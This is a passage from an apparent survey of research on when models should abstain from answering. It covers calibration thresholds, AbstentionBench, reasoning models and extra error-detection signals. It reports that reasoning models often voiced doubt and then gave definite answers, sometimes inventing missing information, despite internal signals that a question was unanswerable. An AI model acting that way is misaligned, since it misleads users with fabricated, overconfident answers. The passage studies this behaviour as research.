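The two P(True) filters rank answers in the same order, so the difference between their results comes entirely from calibration, which turned a loss into a gain on TriviaQA. The trained filter also ranked answers better, scoring a right answer above a wrong one 85.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for P(True). It could therefore release more answers with fewer errors.

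On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than always abstaining would have. The grader required an exact match with a listed answer, which may partly explain the low scores. A partial review found right answers that the grader had marked wrong, and correcting these brought the trained filter's score close to zero. Reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results across training runs, possibly because it compares several sampled responses to the same question. If all the responses are answers rather than abstentions, changing τ lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison does not train the model to abstain more.

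### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling models how a test penalizes errors. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Moon told each model that it would earn 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so it should answer only if its chance of being right exceeded t.

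At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and not to the threshold. Without the instruction, the same change in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it.

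Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their chance of being right is the same. This happened on up to 40% of questions for one model. Even when Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, changing the threshold barely affected whether they gave it, so poor knowledge of their own accuracy wasn't the only problem.

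Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion weights, also barely responded to the threshold t when instructed to answer or abstain. These results don't cover the strongest models. In an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models did abstain more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

An external threshold on calibrated P(True) does enforce the rule, because raising the threshold can only reduce the number of answers. The method still needs suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, the model answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than always abstaining. With calibration on PopQA instead, the model was too cautious on TriviaQA.

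### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions call for abstention however much the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what dose of a medicine to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets of more than 35,000 questions that lack key information, rest on false premises, have no known answer or call for abstention for other reasons. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its verdicts matched human labels 88% of the time.

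Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, and none handled every kind of unanswerable question well. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made matters worse. Two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They also abstained less often in mathematics and science, where the training had improved their accuracy on answerable questions.

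In AbstentionBench, reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when those signals indicate that it isn't. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models in AbstentionBench, with little increase in unnecessary abstention.

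These models are now old, but Zhang and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that an external threshold can work well with a reasoning model. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training for accuracy and then using the probe gave an average error rate 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's. On the two models without built-in reasoning, its average error rate was 0.30 points higher than TruthRL's. All the questions had answers, however, so these results don't show that the probe would detect a missing weight or a false premise in a question.

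Confidence in an answer may be the wrong signal for identifying unanswerable questions. Kamath and colleagues tried setting a threshold on their BERT model's confidence, which scored 53.1%, barely better than the 48.9% from always giving the most common response. The error predictor scored 54.0%. A model that has learned to find the most plausible phrase in a passage can assign high confidence to that phrase even if it doesn't answer the question.

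### What a second signal adds

A confidence threshold catches errors on inputs that make the model less confident, such as ambiguous pictures or questions on which its sampled answers disagree. It misses errors the model makes with high confidence. A second signal is useful if it responds to those errors, but many signals mostly repeat what confidence already shows.

Kalita and Singh explain why this is true of one popular check, which makes six mild changes to a picture and tests whether the answer stays the same. They prove that a change can alter the answer only if

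lead ≤ √2 × (size of the change in the logits)

where the lead is that of the top class over its nearest rival in the original picture. A confident answer has a large lead, so mild changes rarely alter it, whether it is right or wrong. On ordinary pictures, the check was worse than confidence at detecting errors, although it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

The check was more useful when something had distorted the network's confidence. Kalita and Singh altered pictures to fool the network, changing each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels. The check scored ordinary pictures better than altered ones 83% of the time, while confidence did so 37% of the time and chance would give 50%. The check also helped with noisy pictures, but not with other kinds of shift. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but attacks that try to do so change the network's answer less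 often.

Distance from the training data is another possible signal. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) combines it with the logits and reports more reliable abstention under shift. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, 2024) instead proposes scores based on the gap between a network's top choices, and finds them more reliable than earlier scores on shifted pictures and pictures of unknown classes.

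Engineers can also train a model to predict and to decide when to abstain at the same time. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) tested this on 18 datasets where the model predicts a number and a range around it. On inputs with extreme values, the trained component's abstention rate rose by a median of 19.3 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for a threshold on the width of the range. Abstaining more often is an improvement only if the withheld predictions would have been less accurate.

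*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combined an instruction telling language models to abstain with a filter that measured agreement between samples and between phrasings, as well as overlap with the supplied text. When two sources in the text contradicted each other, the filter let GPT-4o's answer through 70% of the time because the model consistently repeated one source. The instruction prevented these errors but caused the model to decline one of ten answerable questions. Adding the filter to the instruction didn't help GPT-4o, but it raised the weaker GPT-3.5's abstention rate from 62% to 100% in a test where the correct response was always to abstain.

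### The cost of abstaining too often

A system can avoid every error by never answering, so a low error rate alone is weak evidence that it is useful. In Moon's test at t = 0.5, models instructed to answer or abstain answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. With a threshold calibrated on the test questions, models answered 46% and got 71% of those right. Despite the higher error rate, the threshold gained 0.092 points per question over always abstaining, compared with 0.025 for the instruction.

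Adding a second reason to abstain can have the same drawback. Suppose a model would get 90 of 100 questions right. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0, answering everything scores 90 − 30 = 60. A confidence threshold withholds 5 wrong answers and 10 right ones, which raises the score to 80 − 15 = 65. A second check then withholds 3 more wrong answers and 12 more right ones, and the score falls to 68 − 6 = 62. It falls because 80% of the answers the second check withholds are right, and by Chow's rule, withholding them would be worthwhile only if fewer than 75% were right.
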